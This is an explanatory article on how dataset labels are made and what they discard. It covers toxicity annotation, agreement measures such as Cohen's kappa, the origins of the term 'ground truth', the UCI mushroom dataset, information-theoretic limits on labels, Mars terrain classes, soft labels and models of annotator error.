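# What Dataset Labels Leave Out: How Annotation Simplifies the World, and What Follows for AI Models and Their Evaluation

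## What a dataset label is and how one is made

A dataset label is the word, category or number that someone attaches to an item in a dataset as the answer a model should give. For example, a photograph might get the label "dog", a school essay a 4, and an online comment "toxic". In training, developers adjust a model until its outputs match the labels on one part of the dataset. In evaluation, they count how often its outputs match the labels on the part they held back. Generative systems learn largely from unlabelled text and images. Their developers still need labelled examples to test them, as Florian Jaton, who spent 30 months embedded with AI teams, points out in *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, published in Issues in Science and Technology.

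The annotator is the person or model that assigns the labels. The dataset's ground truth is the set of labels that developers treat as correct, whether or not they are.

A label contains far less information than the thing it stands for. That is largely its purpose, because nobody can count or compare a million comments without first reducing them to something countable. The reduction causes problems when it removes something that matters for a later use. People who use the finished dataset often can't tell that this has happened, since the file holds the labels and little or nothing about how they were made.

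### From a comment to the word "toxic"

Suppose a reader of a local newspaper's website writes "People like you shouldn't be allowed to vote" under a story about parking charges. The newspaper wants software that hides nasty comments, and it needs labelled examples to train it on. (The newspaper and the comment are invented. The datasets and studies below are real.)

The team first has to choose a construct, which is the concept the label will stand for. They could choose rudeness, breach of the house rules or threat, but they choose toxicity. The label will therefore not record whether the comment was on topic or whether its writer had a point about parking.

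The dataset's makers then define the label, for example as "language likely to drive a reasonable reader out of the discussion". This definition settles some cases but not others. It is unclear whether a comment counts if it humiliates a reader who stays. The definition also doesn't specify who is reasonable.

The team next writes the annotation scheme, which lists the permitted labels and the rules for applying them. Theirs has two labels, "toxic" and "not toxic", so it doesn't record how toxic a comment is. This matters because many comments fall in the middle. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants using a graded scale rated 53% of the comments "not toxic", 39% "slightly" or "moderately" toxic and 8% "very" or "extremely" toxic. Someone converting those ratings to yes or no could report that 47% of the comments were toxic or that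 8% were, depending on where they set the cutoff. Stack Overflow (2018), the question-and-answer site for programmers, kept a middle category by having comments rated as fine, unwelcoming or abusive.

The team also needs an annotation instrument, meaning everything an annotator sees and has to answer. Theirs is a web page that shows one comment and two buttons, without the rest of the thread. In that thread, the person the comment addresses had just admitted to choosing councillors by tossing a coin, and the two of them have teased each other under parking stories for years. An annotator who knew this might well choose differently. *A Study towards Contextual Understanding of Toxicity in Online Conversations* describes controlled experiments in which the conversational context and the annotators' gender, age and politics affected toxicity judgements. Stack Overflow's raters, unlike this team's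 annotators, saw the whole comment thread and rated each comment within it. Having only two buttons also forces an undecided annotator to guess, and a guess looks the same in the file as a confident answer. The page has no box for reasons either.

Five annotators now apply the instrument. One has had this same sentence thrown at her because of her accent, and presses "toxic" at once. Two more press it after some hesitation. The fourth takes the comment for a joke, and the fifth finds it rude but can't imagine anyone leaving over it. The file records only three votes for "toxic" and two against. Real differences like the one between the first and fifth annotators also appeared in the 2021 study, where participants' own experience with harassment was one influence on what they perceived as toxic. Participants disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments, counting disagreement about whether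 they would be comfortable seeing the comment on any platform. Even when everyone agreed that a comment was toxic, they could differ over whether it was, for example, a threat or an insult.

The last step is aggregation, which combines several annotators' labels into one. By majority vote, the comment becomes "toxic". This is a hard label, a single category per item, and it is identical to the label on a comment that all five annotators called toxic. It doesn't record that two annotators disagreed or who they were.

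A soft label keeps more information by recording the share of votes for each option, here 0.6 for "toxic" and 0.4 for "not toxic". Civil Comments, one of the best-known toxicity datasets, uses soft labels. According to TensorFlow's description, each comment's toxicity value is the fraction of annotators who labelled it toxic. If 7 out of 10 do, the model's target is 0.7. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that 3 to 10 people rated each comment, though some comments had up to thousands of raters, and that the aim was to let a model predict how likely an individual is to find a comment toxic.

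Soft labels also lose information. The version of *Civil Comments* on Hugging Face has 1,804,874 training comments, each with its text and seven numbers. Three votes out of five and six out of ten both become 0.6, although the second is better evidence. One of the seven numbers is for severe toxicity, which restores some of the information about degree that a yes-or-no question discards. This version leaves out the thread and the raters, though Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the dataset, later released the individual annotations. The next section gives a partial mathematical answer to how much information either kind of label can hold at most.

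### Measurement in four stages

Social scientists have dealt with this sort of problem for decades, because the things they study, such as democracy or ideology, are no easier to observe than toxicity. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought their vocabulary to computer science. A construct in their sense is an abstraction, like socioeconomic status or the effectiveness of a teacher, that nobody can measure directly. Researchers infer it from things they can observe, and every such inference rests on assumptions that may be wrong. (The observable thing need not come from an annotator. A hospital's spending records can serve as a proxy label for medical need.)

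*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to evaluate generative AI, divides the work into four processes, adapted from a scheme that the political scientists Adcock and Collier published in 2001.

*Systematisation* narrows the background concept, the loose collection of things people mean by a word, to an explicit definition tied to something observable. A team does this before hiring annotators. Wallach and colleagues give the example of text that demeans social groups. A team might consider only women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, then find in the research literature that scholars recognise demeaning text by particular linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. The number of times each pattern occurs in a text becomes a variable, and the sum of these counts is the measurement.

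*Operationalisation* turns the definition into a working procedure. The team first decides who will annotate. Sociolinguists know the patterns, members of the groups know how it feels to be the target, and crowdworkers are cheapest but may need more training. The team also writes guidelines with examples and counterexamples, runs pilots and decides how to combine the annotators' answers. This stage covers the annotation scheme, the annotation instrument and the aggregation rule.

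*Application* is the labelling itself. It requires a sample of items, and the choice of sample limits what anyone can conclude from the results.

*Interrogation* means asking whether the resulting numbers deserve belief.

The newspaper's team did some of the first process, most of the second and third, and none of the fourth. Wallach and colleagues say this is typical of machine learning, where researchers tend to jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. Their examples include StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models. Both give a general definition of a stereotype and rely on crowdworkers, who had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. Workers could disagree about this, so it is hard to establish what a score on either test measures.

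One practical reason to keep the first two processes apart is that people who would never read a scoring script can still argue about a definition. In the demeaning-text project, which drew on the researchers' own experience in industry, the list of patterns had left out calling people with disabilities "inspirational". A person with a disability can spot that omission much more easily in a written definition than in a trained classifier.

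### Reliability and validity

Examining a dataset's labels means checking their reliability and validity. Labels are reliable if repeating the labelling gives the same result, and valid if they capture the construct they are meant to capture.

Jacobs and Wallach explain the difference with a person's height. Write h for the true height and ĥₙ for the nth measurement of it. Then

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where εₙ is the error in that measurement. With a ruler, the errors come from a tilted hand or coarse markings, and it is often reasonable to assume that they scatter evenly around zero. In that case the average of many measurements converges on h. Each reading is a little unreliable and the procedure still arrives at the right answer. Now suppose the heights come from profiles on dating websites. Men and women both overstate their height there, men more often and by more. Averaging a thousand profiles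 gives a very stable figure, and it is too high. The size of the error also depends on gender, so a comparison between men and women comes out wrong too.

Adding annotators reduces labeling errors caused by misclicks and lapses of attention, since these tend to cancel out. It doesn't reduce errors that all the annotators share. If everyone sees a comment without the rest of its thread, fifty annotators are about as likely to mislabel it as five.

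The most direct test of reliability, called test-retest reliability, is to give the same annotator the same items again after some time. Researchers rarely do this. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites a search of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research that found 56 reporting such a check. Researchers also have no settled practice for how long to wait before asking again.

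Validity is harder to test. For an abstract construct there is no independent answer key to compare the labels with, and if one existed nobody would need annotators. (An obvious mistake can still be visible without a key. As Harvey and colleagues note, "strawberry" is the wrong label for a photograph of a tree even if nobody knows the species.) Researchers therefore collect indirect evidence of several kinds. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models used as judges, summarises some of the standard ones and Wallach and colleagues give a longer list. In the newspaper's case they would look something like this:

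- **Face validity:** the labels look sensible to someone who reads through a sample of them.
- **Content validity:** the definition and the scheme cover all the important parts of toxicity and nothing else.
- **Convergent validity:** the labels correlate with those from another, already validated, way of measuring toxicity.
- **Discriminant validity:** the labels do not simply track something different, such as swearing or negative sentiment.
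- **Predictive validity:** the labels help to predict related events, such as readers abandoning a thread.
- **Hypothesis validity:** the labels bear out what people already know about toxicity, for example that it draws complaints.
- **Consequential validity:** using the labels has acceptable effects. A filter that suppresses people's accounts of the abuse they have suffered would count against them.

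None of these checks is decisive alone, and a set of labels can do well on some and badly on others. Validity also depends on the purpose. Labels that are good enough for ordering a moderator's queue may be a poor basis for banning people, so Wallach and colleagues want the checks repeated whenever someone uses an instrument in a new setting.

### What agreement measures

Most teams do something simpler. They have two or more annotators label the same items and report how often the labels match. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people pressing buttons at random will match some of the time. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

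κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, the share of items on which the two annotators match, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each annotator kept their own overall rate of "toxic" and "not toxic" but assigned labels without regard to the comments. Kappa is 1 when the annotators match on every item, 0 when their agreement equals the agreement expected by chance, and negative when they match less often than that.

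Take two annotators and 100 comments:

| | Second: toxic | Second: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First: toxic** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **First: not toxic** | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 80 of the 100 comments, so pₒ = 0.8. Each labels half of the comments "toxic". By chance, both would choose "toxic" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the comments and "not toxic" on another 0.25, so pₑ = 0.5. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means their agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

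The correction can be large when one label is rare. Suppose that, out of 100 comments, the two annotators both call 5 "toxic" and 85 "not toxic", and disagree on the remaining 10, with each calling 5 of those "toxic". They match 90% of the time. But each says "not toxic" on 90 comments, so they would match on 82% by chance, and kappa is only about 0.44. Partly for reasons like this, researchers have kept proposing alternatives. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 22 published agreement measures, many of them mathematically equivalent, and report that the field has no clear threshold for a good score.

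A deeper limitation remains whichever of the 22 is chosen. Suppose both annotators misread the guidelines and take "toxic" to mean "contains a swear word", and each marks the same 50 of the 100 comments as toxic. Observed agreement is 1, chance agreement is 0.5, and kappa is (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 1. Yet they have marked "that's bloody brilliant" as toxic and "People like you shouldn't be allowed to vote" as not toxic. The formula compares the two columns of labels only with each other, not with the comments or the definition, so kappa can be perfect whatever errors the annotators share. Harvey and colleagues warn that annotators may agree while systematically misinterpreting the concept, and that it is a mistake to treat their agreement as evidence of validity.

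A low kappa may mean that the annotators were careless, or that they read the comment carefully and came to different, defensible conclusions, which researchers call human label variation. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of annotation problems, each with its own remedy, and an agreement score alone is not enough to tell them apart.

### Where "ground truth" comes from

"Ground truth" is an odd name for the output of a vote, though it made more sense in its original setting. In *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, Woodhouse (2021), who works in remote sensing, traced the phrase through dictionaries, newspapers and declassified files. Its general sense of a fundamental truth goes back at least to an English poem of 1833. The technical sense seems to come from military reconnaissance. Woodhouse found it in several documents from early 1964 in the CIA's online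 archive, one of which defines it in a footnote as determining the actual state of the surface in support of airborne sensors. Another lists the information required, including hourly weather reports for the preceding day, flash photographs, airport logs and an analysis of the exposed materials in each target area. The first civilian use in remote sensing that he cites is in a 1965 conference volume, in a speaker's remarks about checking sensor data against direct observations at a planet's surface.

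The "ground" in "ground truth" was literal. An analyst who thought an aerial photograph showed wheat could send somebody to the field to look. But a 1972 NASA report noted that the term had already fallen into disfavour, partly because collection errors had sometimes made the "truth" false, and suggested "surface observations" instead.

The suggestion did not catch on. Woodhouse counted about 6,000 remote-sensing articles that use "ground truth" in the title, abstract or keywords, and more than 27,000 in other fields, including over 22,000 in computer science and engineering. In *Ground Truthing in Digital Technoculture*, Tollmann (2024) mentions a 1977 source that already treats an original image as the ground truth. She writes that the ground has become a metaphor in machine learning, since the check no longer involves the surface of the earth.

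The "ground truth" metaphor does little harm for wheat, because someone can visit the field and check the label. Toxicity labels can't be checked this way, and the nearest equivalent is to ask more people. Even for satellite data, Woodhouse prefers to read the term as "the accepted reference value", which leaves open who accepted it and on what basis. *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024) warns that users tend to assume their reference data are perfect, though they rarely are, and that errors in the data can make a classifier's apparent accuracy very different from its real accuracy. If one reference label in ten is wrong, a classifier that gets every item right scores 90%, while one that matches every label, including the wrong ones, scores 100%.

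Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that every ground truth is a human construction, including instrument readings, because someone chose the equipment, the categories and the people whose judgement would count. This is easy to accept for labels of toxic language, but one of their examples is whether a mushroom is poisonous, which looks much more like a plain fact.

### The mushrooms of unknown edibility

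In April 1987, Jeff Schlimmer donated a dataset about mushrooms to a public collection at the University of California, Irvine. Each of its 8,124 rows describes a hypothetical specimen from one of 23 species, using 22 attributes such as odour, cap colour and habitat. Each specimen is labelled either edible or poisonous. The descriptions come from a 1981 Audubon Society field guide.

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Mushroom* (1987) page explains that the guide identified each species as definitely edible, definitely poisonous, or "of unknown edibility and not recommended", and that the dataset combines the last two categories into one poisonous class. The dataset has 4,208 edible rows and 3,916 poisonous ones, but the labels don't show how many of the 3,916 describe mushrooms known to be poisonous and how many describe mushrooms of unknown edibility. The 22 attributes don't include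 the species name, so a reader can't look the species up in the guide. The dataset uses a question mark in the 2,480 rows where the type of stalk root is unknown, but it has no such mark for unknown edibility.

The merger makes sense for a forager, since the advice in both cases is not to eat it. If the labels are meant to measure what is "safe to recommend", they are valid. But the label is "poisonous", and for a researcher who wants to learn which features go with toxins, that label is unsupported in an unknown number of rows. These are not label errors, because they follow the dataset's own scheme exactly. Measuring agreement between annotators would not reveal the problem either, because any two people who applied the merging rule to the guide would produce the same column and a kappa of 1.

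High accuracy does not reveal the problem. The notes in *Mushroom Database* (1987), which later contributors extended, include short rules that other researchers extracted from the data. The first rule, that a mushroom is poisonous unless it smells of almond or anise or has no smell, correctly labels 98.52% of the rows. Adding a rule about green spore prints raises the accuracy to 99.41%, and two more rules raise it to 100%. The same notes repeat the field guide's statement that there is no simple rule for determining whether a mushroom is edible. The extracted rules don't contradict this statement, because they only predict a two-way label on invented specimens of 23 species.

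In *Mushroom data creation, curation, and simulation to support classification tasks* (2021), Wagner, Heider and Hattab found that the dataset was still regularly used after more than thirty years, often in teaching, to show how simple such a task is. They considered it a poor example for this, and pointed out that nobody had published the method for generating the hypothetical specimens. They built a larger replacement with 173 species, on which a simple linear classifier did worse than on the original. Högberg and colleagues observe that nobody knows how many of the papers based on the original dataset would have reached different conclusions with all three categories.

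## What theory says a label can and cannot carry

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures how much information a label can carry. Its unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The newspaper's label, "toxic" or "not toxic", can carry one bit. A label with four possible categories can carry two bits, and one with eight can carry three. In general, a label from K categories carries at most log₂ K bits. The image benchmark ImageNet-1k has 1,000 categories, which allows just under 10 bits per photograph. Doubling the number of categories to 2,000 would add only one more bit.

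Soft labels can carry more information than hard labels, and the maximum depends on how many different vote counts are possible. Five annotators choosing between two labels can produce six results, from 0–5 to 5–0, so their vote share can carry at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. Ten annotators can produce eleven results, which raises the maximum to about 3.5 bits.

A label reaches its ceiling only if every category is equally common. Otherwise the average content per item is the entropy,

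H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of items in category i. In the 2021 study of diverse perspectives, the three levels of toxicity (53%, 39% and 8% of the comments) carry 1.31 bits per comment. A yes-or-no label carries 1.00 bit if the cutoff is below the middle level and 0.40 if it is above. The annotators do the same work in all three cases.

The number of bits in a label doesn't show what that information is about. Högberg and colleagues describe a catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars whose makers counted a crater as fresh only if they had one image from before it appeared and another from after. Some fresh craters were probably labelled "not fresh" because no earlier image existed, so part of the label's information is about which places had already been photographed.

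What a label drops is gone from the label for good. Write X for the comment, L for its label and Z for anything that someone computes from the label alone. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, then holds:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; L)

Here the mutual information, I(X; L), is the number of bits the label gives about the comment. Cleaning the labels, reweighting them or training a larger model on them can't raise it. This limit applies only to what can be learned from the label alone. The newspaper still has its comments and can ask new annotators about them, but users of the mushroom dataset have no original items to annotate again.

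### When a label loses nothing that matters

Labelling is meant to discard detail. Statisticians have a precise way to say when that detail isn't needed, which goes back to Ronald Fisher's work in the 1920s. A summary is sufficient for a question if the full data would add nothing to the answer. Suppose somebody tosses a coin 100 times. If the tosses don't influence one another, the number of heads is sufficient for estimating how often the coin lands heads. But a statistician who wants to check whether the tosses influence one another also needs their order.

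Similarly, a label is sufficient for a decision if the same action is right for any two items that share the label. Finding one pair of items with the same label but different right actions is enough to show that the label is insufficient.

The newspaper's majority-vote label is sufficient if the policy is to hide whatever most annotators find toxic. It stops being sufficient if the editor decides to hide only comments that at least four in five annotators find toxic. A comment with three votes out of five and one with five out of five are both labeled "toxic", but the new policy should hide only the second. The vote share would be sufficient for both policies and for any other cutoff, but not for an editor who wanted to know whether the objections came from the people the comment was about. Similarly, the mushroom labels are useful to a forager but leave out much of what a toxicologist needs.

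So the reply is right about any decision that someone has specified in advance. It doesn't cover the decisions that later users bring to a finished dataset, because nobody can check whether a label is sufficient for a decision that nobody has thought of yet. Published datasets attract many such decisions. The UCI Adult dataset, for example, began as a demonstration for a data visualisation program, and Högberg and colleagues cite it as a case where researchers have gone far beyond the original use.

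### Fourteen kinds of Martian ground

A project to map possible landing sites for the European Space Agency's Rosalind Franklin rover shows how coarser labels can raise a model's score while making its output less informative. In *NOAH-H, a deep-learning, terrain classification system for HiRISE*, Barrett, Balme and colleagues (2020) sorted about 1,500 squares of ground, each 128 metres across, into 14 terrain classes using images taken from orbit. They then trained a neural network to label the rest, and it scored 74.15% on the 14 classes. When the team merged the classes into broader groups (five in the final maps), the score rose to 92.33%.

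Högberg and colleagues retell this case and call the two figures accuracy, but the team measured mean intersection over union. For each class, this measure takes the area that both the experts and the network assigned to the class and divides it by the area that either assigned to it. It then averages the results over all classes. *Mawrth Vallis, Mars, classified using the NOAH-H deep-learning terrain classification system* (2023) reports that both figures come from the 10% of labelled squares that the team had held back.

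The results improved because most of the network's mistakes were between neighbouring surface classes that the merger put in the same group. Many of these classes shade into one another, from smooth to rough. In a separate check of sample locations, the network was right at the exact pixel in 53% of them and right about the surrounding landscape in 72%. Combining the classes raised the landscape figure to 88%.

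How much information does each version convey? A rough answer is possible if the classes are equally common and the errors fall evenly on all the wrong classes. With K classes and error rate e, the network's output then conveys

I = log₂ K − H(e) − e · log₂(K − 1)

bits about the expert's label. The first term is the most that the label could hold. H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the uncertainty about whether the network is right, and the last term is the uncertainty about which other class is correct when it's wrong. The table works this out twice. The first calculation takes the published scores as if they were accuracies, rounded to 74% and 92%. The second converts them to the accuracies that they would imply under the same two assumptions, using accuracy = 2s / (1 + s) for a score s.

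| | 14 classes | 5 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Most a label could hold | 3.81 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Published score, taken as accuracy | 74% | 92% |
| Information conveyed | 2.02 bits | 1.76 bits |
| Accuracy implied by the score | 85% | 96% |
| Information conveyed | 2.65 bits | 2.00 bits |

This calculation is illustrative. It assumes that the errors were evenly spread, which the team's own analysis contradicts, and that boulder fields are as common as bare rock, for which there is no evidence. But the direction of the change doesn't depend on either assumption. Merging classes in both the expert labels and the network's output leaves every correct pixel correct, so accuracy can't fall. Merging is also a form of processing, so the information can't rise. In the extreme case, where the only class is "Mars", every network would be 100% accurate and convey 0 bits.

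(Högberg and colleagues describe the second result as coming from a newly trained classifier, for which there would be no such guarantee. The Mars team writes of combining the classes.)

The formula is a special case of a theorem that Robert Fano proved in the 1950s. Fano's inequality states that, at an error rate of e, the remaining uncertainty is at most H(e) + e · log₂(K − 1). Evenly spread errors are the worst case, so for equally common classes the true figure is at least as high as the one in the table. The inequality is also useful in reverse, because any remaining uncertainty sets a minimum error rate. Take comments on which readers split 60 to 40. The uncertainty about what a randomly chosen reader will answer is 0.97 bits, so no model can predict that answer with an error rate below 40%, however large it is. (Researchers who collected many labels for the same emotional texts have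 measured ceilings of this kind.)

The same reasoning applies to anyone who has only the five-group map and needs the original classes. If the 14 classes are equally common, the best strategy is to guess one class for each group, which is right 5 times in 14, or about 36% of the time.

Which scheme is better depends on what the labels are for. The team set the boundary between small and large ripples of windblown material so that a rover could probably cross the small ones. The five groups keep that distinction but combine isolated large ripples with unbroken fields of them. That is fine for estimating how much of a site is hazardous, but a driver needs to tell the two apart, because they could steer around an isolated ripple but not an unbroken field. Högberg and colleagues therefore leave the choice to the mission's planners, who know which distinctions they need and how much error they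 can accept.

The Mawrth Vallis study also shows the limits of merging labels. The team compared the network's map with an older hand-drawn one, in which the mapper had graded patches of ridges as covering 20%, 50% or 100% of the ground. The network's classes only separate continuous ridges from discontinuous ones, so the team had to combine the 20% and 50% grades before comparing the maps. Merging the grades took one step, but adding the missing grade to the network's scheme would have required relabelling the images.

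### What soft labels add

How much do soft labels help a model in practice? Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2022), in *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*, compared them with hard labels by counting comparisons of the form "is x closer to y than to z?", where x, y and z are items or the typical members of classes. Each answer is worth at most one bit. A hard label of "dog" implies that the photograph is closer to the typical dog than to the typical wolf or ship. A soft label also ranks the wolf above the ship. For n items and K equally common classes, the numbers of comparisons that the labels settle are

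hard labels: n(K − 1) + n²(1 − 1/K)

soft labels: Kn(K + n − 2) / 2

A few values show the pattern:

| | Possible comparisons | Settled by hard labels | Settled by soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 items, 10 classes | 3,420 | 180 (5.3%) | 900 (26.3%) |
| 100 items, 100 classes | 3,940,200 | 19,800 (0.5%) | 990,000 (25.1%) |
| 1,000 items, 10 classes | 513,621,360 | 909,000 (0.2%) | 5,040,000 (1.0%) |

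With one example per class, soft labels still determine about a quarter of the comparisons as the dataset grows, while the share determined by hard labels shrinks towards zero. With many examples per class, both shares fall at a similar rate. Sucholutsky and colleagues see this as one reason why cheap hard labels work well for very large datasets and richer labels are worthwhile for small ones.

However, the counts overstate the information in the labels. Ten hard labels from ten classes can hold at most 33 bits in Shannon's sense, so the 180 comparisons in the first row can't all be independent, and many follow from the others. The paper notes this and defines its count as what a naive learner could extract by taking each comparison at face value. It also notes that the count omits what models learn from the photographs. Real models can, for example, treat two nearly identical images alike,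 so they can get more out of a dataset than its labels contain.

The same paper tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The team had several kinds of human soft label for the 10,000 test images, including averages of about 50 hard labels per image and more than 500,000 new judgements made with sliders. As a control, the team also used label smoothing, a common technique that takes some probability from the chosen class and spreads it evenly over the others. Smoothing makes a label softer without adding information about the image.

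The team scored models by cross-entropy, which measures how badly their predicted probabilities fit. Lower is better, and spreading probability evenly over ten classes would score 2.30. With 80 training images per class, models scored 1.80 with hard labels, 1.67 with the averaged human votes and 1.71 with the control, heavy smoothing. With 8 images per class, the scores were 2.20, 2.15 and 2.13 respectively. Most of the benefit on this measure therefore seems to come from making the model less overconfident, which doesn't require any knowledge of what annotators thought.

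Another of the paper's tests gives better evidence that the votes contain real information. The team used each kind of label to estimate how similar pairs of images were, then compared the estimates with 49,500 direct human judgements. Human soft labels generally improved the match, but past a certain point softer labels made it worse. Smoothed labels did not improve the match. Human soft labels also had a larger advantage over hard labels when the test images came from sources less like the training set.

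Full soft labels are expensive. Sucholutsky and colleagues assumed that one costs K times as much as a hard label, since the annotator has to consider every class. Sugiyama and Uchida (2025), in *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes*, asked which small addition to a hard label would be worth the most. They build a soft label as a mixture,

soft label = λ · (hard label) + (1 − λ) · (extra information)

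and measure its distance from the true probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. This distance splits exactly into two parts. One depends only on whether the extra information gets the proportions among the *other* classes right. The other depends only on whether the mixture gives the chosen class the right probability, which the weight λ can fix by itself.

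Suppose a scrawled digit has a 0.7 chance of being a 1, a 0.2 chance of being a 7 and a 0.1 chance of being a 9. One annotator chooses 1 and correctly reports being 70% sure. If the remaining 0.3 is spread evenly over the nine other digits, the resulting soft label is 0.68 bits from the true distribution. A second annotator also chooses 1 and overstates the confidence at 90%, but adds that the digit could be a 7 or a 9. If the remaining 0.1 is split evenly between those two, the distance is only 0.25 bits, so in this example naming the likely alternatives improves the label more than reporting the right confidence does.

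Sugiyama and Uchida tried this on eight datasets, with λ fixed at 0.9 and one or two runners-up per item. At every training size tested, the resulting models were more accurate than those trained on hard labels, smoothed labels or a model's own earlier predictions. Only models trained on the full true probabilities did better. But no person supplied any of these labels. A neural network produced both the "true" probabilities and the runners-up, so the experiment did not test whether human annotators can name a second choice reliably.

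The theory also fits the experiment less closely than it first appears. The divergence is infinite whenever a soft label gives zero probability to a class with a nonzero chance. Soft labels that name only one or two runners-up give zero probability to all the remaining classes, and a neural network's probabilities are almost never exactly zero. The paper's guarantee then places no limit on the model's error, so the case for the method rests on the measured accuracy.

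### Where the errors come from

So far the expert's label, or the true probability, has stood as given. The other half of the theory is about how labels come to depart from the truth, and whether there is a single truth for them to depart from. The equation for measuring someone's height had one error term. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split it into three. Write Yᵢⱼₜ for the label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t:

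Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

The true label is μⱼ, and βⱼ is the item's difficulty. For example, the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" is hard to label because "that can talk" could grammatically describe the bird or the cage. The annotator's stable tendency is ρᵢ. Someone with no medical knowledge, for instance, might mark the same true claim about vitamin D as false every time. Momentary noise is σᵢⱼₜ, as when a tired annotator gets a fact about Venus wrong after getting it right an hour earlier. Because labels are usually categories, Chew and colleagues pass the sum of these terms through a function that turns it into the probability of a correct label. The terms add on the log-odds scale, so each one multiplies the odds of an error.

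Splitting the error shows what extra annotators can fix. If m annotators each label an item once and the terms are independent, the variance of their average around the truth, on the underlying scale, is

Var(β) + [Var(ρ) + Var(σ)] / m

The second part shrinks as m grows, but the first doesn't. Asking one annotator again and again is worse still, since it reduces only the momentary noise. Item difficulty responds to different measures, such as clearer instructions or showing the rest of the thread. (The independence assumption can fail badly. When medical spending stands in for medical need, for instance, the error can depend on which group a patient belongs to.)

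In this first version everyone is aiming at the same μⱼ, and whoever misses it has made an error. The second version gives each annotator a truth of their own:

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

The new term δᵢⱼ is the stable difference between annotator i's reading of item j and the shared reading. The newspaper's first annotator, who had faced the same remark herself, would have a large δ for the comment about voting but might have none for an insult about football.

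Annotators can make mistakes even if each has their own truth. Chew and colleagues imagine two annotators who both consider sarcasm offensive, but one repeatedly misses it in "Whatever you say, boss". That person's labels are wrong by their own standard. Researchers need more than one round of labels to tell such mistakes from real disagreement.

### A test on 500 items

Few datasets have a second round. Chew and colleagues used one that does, VariErr, which Leon Weber-Genzel and colleagues published in 2024. Its 500 items are pairs of sentences, and the task is natural language inference. The annotator decides whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Given "A man is playing a guitar on a stage", does "A musician is performing for an audience" follow? One careful reader might choose entailment, and another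 might choose neutral because the hall could be empty. (The example is invented.)

Four annotators labelled every item and wrote an explanation for each label. Two months later, the same four judged whether each pair of label and explanation made sense, without knowing who had written it.

For the version with one shared truth, Chew and colleagues treated the label with the most favourable judgements as the consensus and counted departures from it as errors. Ambiguity explained a lot of these errors, while surface features of the text, such as sentence length and shared words, explained almost none. The paper reports that annotators were roughly nine times more likely to mislabel ambiguous items, but that figure is an odds ratio (9.05, 95% interval 7.31 to 11.20). The paper's estimates give a typical annotator about a 6% chance of error on clear items and 35% on ambiguous ones, so the risk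 is closer to six times as high.

Some of this gap comes from the definition. An item counted as ambiguous if the annotators, between them, judged more than one label to be valid. One annotator who departed from the consensus and stood by that choice two months later could therefore make an item ambiguous alone. Chew and colleagues describe the variable as a diagnostic that shows where errors cluster, not a cause.

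In the version with separate truths, an error is a label that its own author later rejected. This gives quite different results. The rate of such reversals varied greatly between annotators but hardly at all between items. The paper's estimates imply that an annotator one standard deviation stricter than average would reject about 21% of their own earlier labels, and one equally far on the lenient side about 2%. Ambiguous items had fewer reversals, with an odds ratio of 0.68. Chew and colleagues read this as a sign that annotators found their own decisions coherent even where others disagreed. But the definition of an error could again explain the result, because an item is more likely to become ambiguous when an annotator stands by an unusual label than when the annotator drops it.

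The evidence is weakest for the momentary-noise term. The paper reports variation between two "trials", but these are two ways of scoring the same label, one of which also takes account of whether its explanation made sense. Nobody labelled anything twice, so differences between the trials can't measure how much an annotator changes from one day to the next.

### One truth or several?

Chew and colleagues also propose a diagnostic for deciding which version suits a dataset. It models the chance that a judge accepts an annotator's label for an item, and divides the variation among the item, the annotator who produced the label, the judge, and the pairing of annotator and judge. If the items account for most of the variation, people are struggling with the same hard cases and a single truth is plausible. If annotators and pairings account for most of it, people probably have stable readings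 of their own.

If an item has one true label, it makes sense to spend money on clearer items and instructions, and to score models against that label. If it has several, Chew and colleagues recommend keeping each annotator's labels and judging models by how well they reproduce the spread of those labels.

For VariErr, the estimated variances were:

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 |
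| Item | 0.94 |
| Pairing of annotator and judge | 0.23 |
| Annotator who produced the label | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that the task is closer to having several truths, but this is hard to accept by their own criteria. They expect separate truths to show up as variances for annotators and pairings that are both far above the variance for items, and here both are far below it. Their conclusion relies on the judges, who did differ widely. But a judge who accepts nearly everything and one who accepts much less may read the sentences the same way and have different standards for what "makes sense".

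The pairings are better evidence in principle, because they would show that certain people understand each other's reasoning. However, in 4 of the 16 pairings an annotator judged their own work. If people tend to find their own explanations convincing, the pairings would vary somewhat even if no two annotators understood each other especially well. The figures best fit a mixture of some items that are hard for everybody and some lasting differences between people, and Chew and colleagues expect most tasks to be such mixtures.

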